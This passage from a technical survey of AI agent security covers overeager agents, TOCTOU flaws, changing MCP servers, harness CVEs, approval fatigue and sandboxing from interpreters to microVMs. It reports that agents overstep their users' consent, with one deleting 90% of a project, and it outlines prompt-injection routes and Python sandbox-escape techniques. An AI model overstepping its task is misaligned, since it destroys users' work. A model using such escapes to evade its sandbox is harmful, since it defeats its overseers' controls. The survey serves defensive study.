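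Qu and colleagues first had to decide what the prompt should say about the limits of the task. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, they ran Claude Code with and without a paragraph in the prompt that stated the scope of the user's consent. Removing the paragraph raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% to 17.1% when Claude Code used the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. They conclude that a test which spells out the scope measures whether an agent can match text, and is weak evidence of its judgement when a user leaves the scope unstated, as most users do.

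The size of this effect is uncertain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and one result without the paragraph fell from 21.1% to 6.6% when they repeated the test with a different random seed. In the main set, where they varied five features of each scenario at once, stating the scope made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Writing "delete only temporary files" does no harm, but it may not help much, and the harness does not enforce it.

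The choice of harness mattered more than the wording. These are the overeager rates in the main set for the three models that ran in all four harnesses:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its tendency to stop and ask before continuing. It completed 74.8% of the tasks, slightly more than the others, so stopping to ask did not obviously make it less useful. The comparison slightly favors OpenHands, because its figures exclude runs that timed out.

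All the rates are probably somewhat too high. When a person rechecked a sample of 50 runs, the rules had caught every overeager run, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were not overeager, all in one type of scenario. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across 20 pairs of agent and model. It adapted its scenarios to elicit the behaviour, so this isn't an estimate of how often ordinary requests lead to it.

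Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that none of those on access control addressed this problem. Permissions fitted to one task, such as CapScope's, should reduce it, because an agent sent to run tests couldn't delete anything. But they wouldn't protect `.env.old` from an agent whose task is to delete files. In that case, the harness can ask the user before the agent deletes any file it wasn't told to remove, or keep deletions reversible until the user has seen them, as YoloFS does.

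### Changes between the check and the use

Suppose an assistant sees that three o'clock is free on a calendar and books a meeting. If a colleague takes the slot between the check and the booking, the booking is wrong even though each step was correct. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaw. It becomes a security problem when an attacker makes the change, for example by replacing a harmless settings file after the agent has inspected it and before a program loads it. In the notation used above, the check evaluates E(f, a, s) for one state s, but the function runs in another.

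Agents are prone to this because a model may take a second or more to read one result and decide on the next call. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test called TOCTOU-Bench from the AgentDojo tasks on which Shi and colleagues tried Progent. They kept the 66 tasks that needed at least two calls and contained no injected instructions. By hand, they judged that 56 of these could go wrong if something changed between one call and a later one. They then tried three defences with the model GPT-4o:

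- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of calls. It recognised 25% of the vulnerable tasks when given the benchmark's model answers, and 14% when given the agent's own plans.
- Joining two calls into one function, so that the model no longer had to think between the check and the action, cut the average gap in the chat tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

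With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The drop in flawed runs is about three tasks out of 66, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans. It may count only the flaws the monitor detected, since 14% of 56 tasks and 12% of 66 both come to about eight, and in that case most of the flaws remained.

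Joining the calls is the more convincing remedy because it gives an attacker far less time to act, though 0.08 seconds may be enough for a program that is already waiting. It also requires a developer to foresee which calls belong together. It cannot fix a version of the problem that affects agents operating web pages, where the check and the use are parts of a single action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies pages that change after the agent has chosen where to click but before the click arrives, so that the same click does something different.

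**Functions that change after review.** A company may vet a server's functions in March and find in April that the server offers something else under the same name. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often this happens in the public registry of the Model Context Protocol, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination under the same identifier, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host. Most of these moves were surely routine, as Kraishan says, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

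The registry doesn't record the definitions of individual functions, so these figures leave out changes in what the functions do. Of the servers that changed, half made their first change on the day they were first published. A user who reviewed such a server when installing it may have reviewed an outdated version.

Studies agree less on how common deliberately misleading descriptions are. Such descriptions can steer a model before any function runs, as in the taxi example from ACE. An earlier survey of 1,899 open-source servers reported hidden instructions in the descriptions of 5.5% of them and ordinary security flaws in 7.2%. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no such descriptions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found six suspicious cases in one registry, four of which were demonstrations.

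The surveys covered different servers with different detectors, and Kraishan's survey searched only for recognisable phrases, so it would miss a disguised instruction. It seems unlikely that one server in twenty contains an open attempt to deceive models. Silent changes look like the more common problem, and they can invalidate a review even when they aren't malicious.

Kraishan recommends *pinning*, in which the user's software records a digital fingerprint of each package and the address of each host when it first uses them, and warns the user if either changes. He also wants the registry to keep versions of function definitions, and to require new consent when a server moves to another host. Pinning works well for code that runs on the user's machine, but it is weaker for a remote server, whose owner can replace the code without changing the address.

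Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before it starts work there. Anthropic has fixed two flaws that let a project's contents take effect before the user had answered. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025), the catalogue entry for CVE-2025-59536, reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code too early, and rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (January 2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2.0.65 through which a hostile project's settings could expose the user's API key, the secret that gives access to a paid Anthropic account.

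Check Point, the security company that reported both flaws, points out that a developer only had to open a hostile project. The harness acted on the project's settings without needing any output from the model. No request reached the dispatcher, so a list of permitted function calls would not have helped. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) records a related flaw, repaired in version 1.0.39, in which plug-ins for Yarn, a program that installs code packages, could run from the project before the user had agreed. As with `pytest`, running a familiar program also ran whatever the project had attached to it.

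Other products have had flaws in their harnesses too. Rashidi mentions the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, where contestants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor through ordinary use. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model or that needed the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic strengthened the trust prompts and changed Claude Code so that it doesn't start external tools or contact servers until the user has agreed. Consent now comes first, as it should, but safety still depends heavily on the user's answer. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user trusts a project, the project's settings can make both Codex and Claude Code run code before the user has typed anything, with no further approval. It advises treating the decision to trust a project as a decision to run its code, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds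 no valuable passwords.

### Lists that are too broad and approvals that nobody reads

People have to write the list and decide about requests it doesn't cover. Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and concern 13 harnesses, show how this goes wrong in practice. They describe 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. The reports show how agents cause harm, but not how often, because most come from complaints that users filed with developers.

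Rigid policies contributed to 130 of the reports. A rigid policy can still allow too much. Several harnesses let an agent write anywhere in the project by default, which has let agents overwrite files of passwords and discard unsaved work. Stricter policies block legitimate steps, because programs often need files outside the project, so users turn the protection off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

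In 80 reports, the user had approved everything automatically. Without automatic approval, a user can face hundreds of questions in a session, and people asked that many tend to stop reading them, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers can become a safety risk. The 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite for Claude Code is consistent with this, although most of the requests may well have been harmless.

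Reading the requests carefully doesn't always help either. In 31 reports, the request gave the user too little information to decide whether to approve it. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but it doesn't show the code inside the script.

Most harnesses let users choose "don't ask again", which adds a rule to the allow-list. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex proposed a script that checked for the file, edited it and verified the result. It then offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file. A rule for that command would be far too broad, but a rule for the exact script would be useless because the agent will never write the same script again. A user who accepts a few such offers can end up with an allow-list that no one would have approved as a whole.

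YoloFS asks the user about files instead of commands. When a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the program and asks whether it may read or write that path. The user can answer for that request only or set a rule for the file or its folder. The rule applies whichever command the agent uses, and the agent cannot change it.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.9 times per task without YoloFS and 0.4 times with it. Codex also averaged 0.4. Claude Code completed 98% of the tasks without YoloFS and 99% with it. A program answered every question and always allowed the access, so the results don't show whether people would make better decisions when they see a path instead of a command. That seems likely if the path leads to a private key, but less likely if it leads to an obscure system file.

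The final review has a similar weakness. A user who approves commands without reading them may also approve a long list of changed files without reading it, though that is one decision per session instead of hundreds. YoloFS also covers only files. It can restore a deleted folder, but a program that has permission to read a secret and can reach the network can send the secret out, and undoing the program's file changes will not reverse that.

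## Interpreters that give generated code only chosen functions

A command such as `pytest` is hard to permit safely because the code it loads can do anything the user can. Some developers instead let the model write a program, but run it in an interpreter where the only outside functions are ones the developer supplied. The program can loop, compare and add freely, but to read a sales figure or send an email it has to call a supplied function, and the harness handles that call.

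### Twelve months in one program

Suppose the developer of the sales assistant adds a month to the arguments of `top_countries`, which raises the number of permitted calls from 350 to 350 × 12 = 4,200. A manager asks which countries were in the top five in every month of 2025. No function answers that directly. With ordinary function calls, the model has to request twelve lists and compare them itself. Alternatively, it can write this:

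```
always = None
for month in range(1, 13):
    top = {row["country"] for row in top_countries(5, 2025, month)}
    always = top if always is None else always & top
print(sorted(always))
```

The third line collects each month's country names, and the `&` in the fourth keeps only the names that have appeared in every month so far.

How much this saves depends on how the model would otherwise have made the calls. If the instructions, schema and question take 1,000 tokens, and each call with its result takes 200, then making twelve calls one after another takes 13 model runs. The harness resends the whole conversation for each run, so the model reads 13 × 1,000 + 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 28,600 tokens in total. A model that requests all twelve months at once runs twice and reads 4,400 tokens, but it can only do this when no call depends on another's result. With the program, the model also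 runs twice but reads only about 2,100 tokens.

The difference grows with longer results. If each call and its result took 2,000 tokens, the separate calls would use 169,000 tokens one at a time or 26,000 in a batch. The program would still use about 2,100, because the lists never pass through the model.

### From CodeAct to Code Mode

In 2024, *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* proposed CodeAct, in which an agent writes all its actions as Python code. The experiments compared code with JSON and plain text on 82 tasks that needed several tools. Code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with the next best format, and took about two fewer turns with code. Weak models gained little, and no open model solved more than 16% in any format. CodeAct used an ordinary Python interpreter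 with existing packages, so its programs could use much more than a chosen set of functions.

Two companies proposed a narrower version in late 2025 for functions offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September, *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, described how the internet company Cloudflare converts each MCP server's functions into TypeScript definitions (TypeScript is a form of JavaScript with declared types). The model is given a single tool that runs code, and the code can call those functions but cannot otherwise reach the internet. Varda and Pai suggested that this works well because models were trained on code from millions of real projects, but mostly on artificial examples of function calls. They gave no figures for the savings.

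Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published in November, describes an agent that copies the transcript of a sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. With ordinary calls, the model has to read the definition of every available function, and the transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. Anthropic put the reduction from using code at a much-quoted 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but this is one favourable case. When the company released the technique as a product feature later that month, *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reported an average reduction of 37% for complex research tasks, from 43,588 tokens to 27,297.

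In early 2026, in a second post titled *Code Mode*, Carey described a Cloudflare server that provides more than 2,500 operations through two functions, one to search for an operation and one to execute code. The two functions' definitions take about 1,000 tokens, whereas listing every operation would take 1.17 million. This 99.9% reduction is somewhat hypothetical, since Carey says the full list would not have fitted into any leading model's input. In March, Cloudflare turned code mode on by default for its portals, the gateways that connect a customer's agents to several servers at once, according to its *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026).

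*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tested whether code also helps models get the right answer. Rai fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, then gave three open models 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 functions. The harness described what each function returns in one set of runs and omitted those descriptions in another.

| Model | Success, JSON calls | Success, code | Success, code without descriptions of results | Tokens per task, JSON calls | Tokens per task, code |
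|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Gemma's small gain could be due to chance, and the tasks came from only 21 templates. But the drop without descriptions is large for two of the models, and it makes sense because a model that writes a program, unlike one that makes ordinary calls, doesn't get each result before writing the code that uses it. It needs a description to specify that `top_countries` returns a list of rows and that the name is under "country". A developer who switches to code should therefore document what functions return, as well as what arguments they take.

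### What happens at each call

A program that makes twelve calls doesn't get to skip the dispatcher. In Anthropic's version, which the company calls programmatic tool calling, the sales program would run like this:

1. The developer marks `top_countries` as a function that programs may call.
2. The model sends its program as the argument of a function call to a code-running tool.
3. Anthropic's service runs the program in a sandbox until it reaches `top_countries`, then pauses it.
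4. The harness receives a request with the function's name and arguments, and a field showing that a program made it.
5. The dispatcher checks the name, the arguments and the user's rights, then runs the developer's code.
6. The harness returns the result to the program, which continues to the next month.
7. After the twelfth month, the model receives what the program printed.

So every effect still belongs to E(f, a) for some permitted function f and accepted arguments a, provided the sandbox holds. The harness loses one safeguard, though, because a model service can restrict a year that the model writes to the list of valid years, but not a year that a program computes. The dispatcher's own check therefore matters more.

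The harness also has to keep checking who the user is. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* says that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and tells developers to put permission checks and any approvals inside the functions. In Cloudflare's design, the program calls an object that represents the server, and software outside the sandbox adds the key to the request. A hostile program can therefore misuse the connection while it runs, but it can't steal a password or key.

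**Data kept out of the model's input.** Text planted in the sales table has no effect on the model if the program only counts country names. Customers' addresses can go from one system to another without entering the model's input. Anthropic suggests that the harness replace such details with placeholders in case the program prints them.

The model also misses things it would have noticed if it had read the monthly lists itself. Suppose the import of March's figures failed and `top_countries` returns an empty list for that month. The program above would then print an empty list, and the model would probably tell the manager that no country was in the top five every month. A model reading all twelve lists would have a fair chance of spotting the gap. A developer who anticipates this mistake can prevent it by making the function raise an error when a month has no data.

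Hiding results from the model protects it only if the program's output contains no planted instructions. In the code-then-execute pattern, the model finishes its program before anything touches untrusted data. Most code-mode systems instead let the model read the output and then write another program. Rai allowed three programs per task. If the first program prints a customer's comment, an instruction planted in that comment can shape the second program. Error messages can have the same effect. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out that systems commonly pass error messages to the model word for word so that it can repair its program, and that a hostile server can control what those messages say. They found that code used fewer tokens and less time than separate calls on ten MCP servers, but they counted 16 classes of attack that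 using code introduces or makes worse.

Reading twelve lists, or all 4,200, is harmless if the manager may see them, but a loop can do harm when it calls a function that changes something. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $50 per order. A program that loops over 2,000 orders can pay out $100,000, and every call passes the dispatcher's check. The model could in principle reach the same total through separate calls, but it would have to run many times, and someone might notice. When the model writes programs, the harness therefore needs to limit the total amount or the number of calls.

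A time limit may not restrict how many calls a program makes. Monty, an interpreter for generated code made by the software company Pydantic, stops its execution clock while a program waits for an outside function, so a program that mostly makes calls uses little of its allotted time. Monty therefore has a separate limit on how many times a program may pause for the host. Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that a program could otherwise keep retrying a call that the host had rejected. Anthropic recommends the feature for functions that are safe to repeat, which include `top_countries` but not a refund.

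### Removing names from ordinary Python

All of this assumes an interpreter that confines the program to the supplied functions. The quickest way to try to build one is to remove the dangerous parts of Python. Python's `exec` accepts a table of the names a program may use, so a developer can supply one that includes `top_countries` and leaves out `open`, which opens files. Unlike a filter on the program's text, the table changes which names are available when the program runs.

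LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, had two functions of this kind, `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`. One of its components used them to answer questions about tables, much like the sales assistant. They limited a program to listed functions and to imports from nine libraries, including pandas. HiddenLayer's *LlamaIndex Vulnerability Report* (2024) showed that the permitted libraries were enough for an attack. Some of their functions can read or write any file, and one can open a type of data file that may contain code. An attacker could trigger the attack with text hidden in a table. The maintainers replied that the functions belonged to an experimental package whose documentation already included a warning to take precautions. That is a reasonable defence, but a developer who sees only the name `safe_eval` may expect more protection.

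Python is hard to confine even if the developer allows no libraries, because its objects carry links to the rest of the running system. A program can get the class of any value, even the number 5. From that class it can reach the ancestor that all Python classes share, and then every other class loaded in the process, including ones that handle files or start programs, without naming anything the developer removed. django-moo's *Verb Sandbox Security Reference*, written for an online world whose players write Python, calls this the "canonical Python sandbox escape" and treats the function that returns an object's class as the most important one to leave out. But a program can also get the class from an attribute of the object, so the developer has to restrict attributes too, on every object the program can reach.

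The agent library smolagents, from the company Hugging Face, runs generated code in its own evaluator, which goes through the program one operation at a time and rejects any operation the developers haven't defined. It blocks imports unless the user has allowed them, and it limits the number of operations. In early 2025, Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* described the evaluator as safer than ordinary Python but "certainly not watertight", and told users who wanted real security to run the code somewhere isolated.

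As warned, attackers could escape version 1.14.0 through modules and functions on the allow-list, according to *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws. GitLab lists version 1.17.0 as the fix. A few months later, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reported another escape, in versions before 1.21.0, through special attributes that the evaluator did not check completely. Although the evaluator was new, it still worked on ordinary Python objects, which kept their links to other objects.

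Hugging Face had also played down the danger by arguing that such attacks would need a tampered model, but JFrog found that a prompt injection was enough. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* advises smolagents users not to extend the list of imports, and to write narrow functions for anything that touches a database or the internet. This limits what the generated code can do, but it can't fix a flaw in the evaluator.

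### Writing an interpreter that never had them

Monty is an interpreter that Pydantic's developers wrote from scratch in Rust. It implements only part of Python and has no file or network functions to remove. It also uses its own objects, so a program that follows the links between them can reach only other parts of Monty. A program that uses a name Monty lacks gets an error, and Pydantic's *Built-in functions* notes that Monty does not fall back on ordinary Python.

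Monty has `eval` and `exec`, which are dangerous in ordinary Python because of what the executed text can reach. In Monty, that text runs under the same limits as the program that executes it. If the developer supplies nothing, a program can calculate, read the clock and draw random numbers, and the developer can turn off the last two.

The drawback is that Monty supports only part of Python. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists what is missing, such as generator functions, the `del` statement and every third-party package. The twelve-month program uses only supported features, but a request for a chart would fail because Monty has no pandas or plotting library. A model that usually writes ordinary Python will sometimes use an unsupported feature. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, had Claude Code examine the version available in May and reported that such programs generally fail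 with a clear error, which the model can use to revise the code.

Speed is a large part of these interpreters' appeal. Pydantic's *Monty* gives 0.8 milliseconds as the time to obtain a fresh sandbox, compared with 195 for a local container and 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service. The comparison favors Monty because its figure is for a worker already waiting in a pool, while the others start from nothing. Even so, the difference would matter for an agent that runs many five-line programs.

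A purpose-built interpreter can still have bugs, and the sandbox's security depends entirely on it. In spring 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret stored outside Monty's sandbox. Hewitt (2026), in *Hack Monty*, reports that somebody did so in less than 48 hours. Rust normally prevents memory errors, but Monty's developers had switched off that protection in a few places, and a bug made Monty discard an object it was still using. Together, these flaws allowed an attacker to run any code. Hewitt finds it somewhat reassuring that about 1.5 million requests produced only one escape, but an attacker needs only one to succeed.

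The developers have since fixed the flaw, and nobody escaped the sandbox in a second round that began at the end of May, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. They also moved Monty out of the harness's process, so it now runs programs in separate worker processes that start without the harness's passwords in their environment. Before that change, Prefect, whose FastMCP library runs models' programs on Monty by default, had conceded in a statement published by Pydantic that with an embedded interpreter "a sandbox escape is a host compromise". Pydantic (2026) released Monty 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it ready for production.

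That separation stops a crash from taking the harness down, but it offers limited protection against a program that takes over a worker. The standard version of Monty uses no container or virtual machine, so that program would be running on the same computer as the harness. By default a worker serves 1,000 sessions before Monty replaces it, and a hijacked worker could observe later sessions. Pydantic recommends a new worker for every session when users don't trust one another.

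Pydantic also makes clear that no interpreter can fix an unsafe supplied function, because the function runs outside Monty with the harness's full permissions. If the developer supplies a function that reads any file it is asked for, the program can read any file the harness can, even when the interpreter works as designed.

### Compiling the interpreter to WebAssembly

A developer who needs more of Python can isolate the whole standard interpreter by compiling it to WebAssembly, or Wasm, a low-level code format that browsers and some servers can run. A Wasm program, called a *module*, has its own block of memory. Each instruction that reads or writes memory gives a position within that block, and the software running the module stops any access past the end. The module has no built-in way to open a file or contact another machine. It can call only the functions that its host passes in at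 the start, called its *imports*.

Developers can compile CPython, the usual Python interpreter, to Wasm because it is a C program. Generated code can still get from an ordinary object to every loaded class, but this only lets it reach the rest of the interpreter inside the module's memory. The classes that normally open network connections have no underlying functions to call. PyMode's *Limitations*, which covers a version of CPython that runs on Cloudflare's servers, lists ordinary network connections and starting other programs among the things that don't work, and points developers to host-provided substitutes for some of them.

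NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* applies the idea to charts, a task that often leads developers to use `exec`. It uses Pyodide, a version of CPython compiled to Wasm for browsers. The model still writes Python to draw the chart, but the server sends the code to the user in a web page instead of running it. The user's browser then loads Pyodide, installs the plotting library and draws the chart. A hostile program would run in the browser of the person who asked the question, away from the server and other users. The company also saves the cost of running the code.

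This protects the server well, but the user less completely. A module's safety depends on its imports, and Pyodide's let Python code use the page's JavaScript by default. A hostile program can then do roughly what the page can do, which may include sending the chart's data to another site or acting under the user's login. Developers can serve the chart from a separate web address that doesn't share the login. Pyodide also starts slowly, taking 2.7 seconds in Pydantic's measurements outside a browser.

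An interpreter such as Monty can also run inside a WebAssembly (Wasm) module. Willison's *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* describes compiling an early version of Monty to Wasm, and Pydantic now supplies a Wasm version. An attacker who exploited another memory error in Monty would still be confined to the module and could call only the functions it imports.

### An allow-list with one entry

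Suppose the sales assistant's model may call only one function, `run_python`, which takes a piece of text as its only argument. The dispatcher refuses calls to any other function and checks that the argument is text of a reasonable length. In form, this is the strictest allow-list possible.

The team can learn almost nothing from the list. The argument is a program, so E(`run_python`, a) contains whatever the interpreter lets program a do. If `run_python` passes the program to `exec`, the program can do everything the harness can do. If it passes the program to Monty with only `top_countries` supplied and a limit of 50 calls, the program can read up to 50 of the 4,200 permitted lists and do some arithmetic. As long as Monty has no flaw, this second assistant is about as safe as one that permits only `top_countries`. The two versions of `run_python` could have identical schemas, so the team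 has to ask which functions are available inside the interpreter and review those.

Even a short list of functions inside the interpreter can allow generated code to do a lot. Programs sent to Cloudflare's `execute` function get one main function for reaching the outside world, which sends a request to Cloudflare's systems. That function can reach more than 2,500 operations, some of which change a customer's security settings. The permissions that the user granted when connecting the agent limit what it can do, so a reviewer has to check them, just as a reviewer of `run_query` has to check the database account.

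The dispatcher's location also affects where individual calls can be checked. With Anthropic's feature, the harness receives each inner call and can refuse it or ask the user. With a Cloudflare portal, the user's own software has one tool, named `code`, and the inner calls happen on Cloudflare's side. A user who clicks "don't ask again" for `code` has approved every function behind the portal, so the portal or the functions themselves have to check individual calls.

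Managers may also want things that a short list of allowed functions can't provide, such as a forecast that uses a statistics library or an analysis of a large file they have just uploaded. Some of that will run in Pyodide. For the rest, `run_python` has to run ordinary Python with ordinary packages, and the operating system or a virtual machine, rather than the language, has to limit what the code can do.

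## Sandboxes built on the operating system and on virtual machines

Suppose a manager asks the sales assistant for a forecast, and `run_python` has to run ordinary Python with a statistics library. The model's program produces the forecast, but because of text planted in the sales table, it also tries to open `/home/ana/payroll.csv`, a private file on the same computer, and to connect to a server at example.net. Python is designed to allow both, so something outside the program has to block them.

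The *kernel*, the core of an operating system, usually enforces a sandbox's limits, because it handles every program's requests for files, memory and network. A program can't read the disk directly and has to make a *system call*. It puts a number for the type of request, along with the arguments, where the kernel will look for them, and then hands over control. The kernel checks whether the program's user account may read the file, and returns either a handle for reading it or an error. Linux has more than 300 types of system call. Without a sandbox, the program runs under the harness's account, so it can read any file the harness can, such as a payroll file, and can open a connection to example.net.

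Sandboxes at this level change what happens between a system call and its result. One useful way to compare them is by their *trusted computing base*, the software and hardware that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A smaller base gives an attacker fewer places to look for a flaw.

### Extra rules for an ordinary process

Linux can restrict a single running program, or *process*, without moving it anywhere. The seccomp mechanism attaches a filter to the process that accepts or refuses each system call based on its number and arguments. The filter can block all internet connections, because a program requests them with plain numbers. It can't single out Ana's file, because a program passes a file name by giving the address in memory where the name is stored. The filter isn't allowed to look up that address, since the program could change the name after the check. The developer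 can therefore accept every request to open a file or refuse them all, but refusing them would stop Python from loading its own libraries. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes seccomp as a way to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach.

Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, can allow access to some files and block others. Before the Python starts, its process gives the kernel a list of folders that it may read or write. If the program then tries to open the payroll file, which is outside those folders, the kernel returns a "permission denied" error. The process can't lift the restriction later, and any program it starts inherits it. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, notes that a process needs no administrator rights to restrict itself this way. Landlock can also limit connections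 to certain ports, the numbers that identify services on a machine, but this does little to block example.net because nearly every website uses port 443.

A small Linux program called bubblewrap hides files and other resources from a process instead of forbidding access to them. It uses *namespaces*, a kernel feature that gives a process a private view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. If the view leaves out Ana's home folder, trying to open it returns a "no such file" error. If the private network has no link to the outside, connections to the outside fail. On macOS, a mechanism called Seatbelt has the kernel check each request against a written policy for the process.

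Developers usually combine several of these mechanisms. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that enforces fixed rules with Landlock and seccomp, and uses a supervisor for decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs. If the developer permits only certain servers, for instance, the kernel pauses the program whenever it tries to connect. The supervisor copies the address, checks its copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't swap in another address after the check.

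Sandlock added only about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and the database program Redis ran as fast inside it as outside. Checking each message against a list of servers added about 35 millionths of a second, far less than a call to a language model takes. Wang and Zheng ran Python, `pytest` and two other common developer tools unmodified after granting access to the tools' temporary folders, but they haven't tested a wider range of software. Sandlock needs Linux kernel 6.12 or later, and it won't start on an older one rather than enforce fewer restrictions without warning.

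All of these rules depend on the kernel, which the restricted program can still call. If a permitted system call has a flaw, the program may be able to run its own instructions inside the kernel, where none of the rules apply. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from the threats that Sandlock covers and recommend a virtual machine for hostile programs from many customers.

### Containers

A *container* combines the same kernel features with a set of files. Docker, the best-known container software, starts the program from an *image*, a stored copy of a small Linux system with Python and its libraries already installed. The payroll file isn't in the image, so trying to open it fails with a "no such file" error unless the developer has *mounted* Ana's home folder, meaning made it visible inside the container. Docker's default network setting permits outgoing traffic, so the program can reach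 example.net unless the developer turns off the network or filters the traffic.

A container brings its own libraries, so it can run almost any Linux program. This convenience is a large part of its appeal, but it doesn't make the barrier stronger. Like a restricted process, a container shares the host's kernel, and Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single flaw in that kernel is enough for an escape.

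Containers also add to the trusted computing base. Docker normally relies on a background service with administrator rights. In *Coding Agents in KVM*, Nagashima (2026) warns that access to this service can expose the host, as can careless mounts or extra privileges. Docker and a similar program, Podman, can run without administrator rights, but this makes networking and resource limits harder to set up, and containers still share the host's kernel.

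In Wang and Zheng's tests, a trivial command took about 44 times as long in Docker as in Sandlock, and Redis in Docker handled about 76% as many requests as it did without a container. They ran these tests on one laptop-class processor, so the ratios may differ on other machines.

### gVisor: a kernel that is an ordinary program

gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's. It is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. When the forecast program asks for the payroll file, gVisor receives the system call, looks through the files that belong to the container, and answers "no such file". The host kernel never receives the program's request. For the connection, gVisor prepares the network traffic with its own code and passes it to the container's network, where the developer's rules still have to decide whether it may leave.

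gVisor needs the host kernel for some of its own work, but only for a limited set of system calls. Suppose Linux has a flaw in a rarely used call. A program in an ordinary container might be able to make that call and exploit the flaw. Under gVisor, it would reach only gVisor's imitation of the call, which is different code. To take over the host, an attacker would usually need one flaw in gVisor and another in the part of the kernel that gVisor uses.

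The imitation isn't perfect. Wang and Zheng mention compatibility problems with build tools that depend on fine details of Linux, and Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. Neither measured the slowdown. A forecast should slow down only a little, because it spends most of its time on arithmetic, which needs no system calls. Installing a library with thousands of small files would probably slow down more.

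### MicroVMs: a kernel for each sandbox

A *virtual machine* (VM) is a simulated computer with its own complete operating system, the *guest*. A *microVM* has only a few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and has less code to attack. Firecracker creates microVMs, and *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that Amazon runs customers' programs in them. Kata Containers runs containers in lightweight VMs, so developers can keep their existing container images.

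In a microVM, the guest's kernel handles the request for the payroll file. It is a real Linux kernel, but it searches a virtual disk that the host prepared, and that disk doesn't contain Ana's home folder. For the connection, the guest passes traffic to a virtual network card, and the host decides whether to forward it.

If the program exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it controls everything in the guest. To reach the host, it still has to exploit a flaw in one of the virtual devices or in the *hypervisor*, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. On Linux the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the host kernel. The host kernel therefore remains in the trusted computing base, but a microVM greatly reduces the set of kernel operations a hostile program can request.

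Virtual machines are faster than their reputation suggests, because most calculations run directly on the processor. Nagashima cites two independent studies of ordinary KVM machines. In one, the Linux kernel compiled at 95.9% of the machine's normal speed, and in the other, a set of parallel computing tests had an overhead of 6%. The memory overhead is often larger, because each guest needs enough memory for its own operating system.

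| Arrangement | What must work correctly | Rough start-up time | Effect of a serious flaw in Linux's handling of system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Host kernel, program that sets the rules | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Program may control the host |
| Container | Host kernel, container software and its settings | 300 ms | Program may control the host |
| gVisor | gVisor, the parts of the host kernel it uses, container software | 200 ms | Often out of the program's reach |
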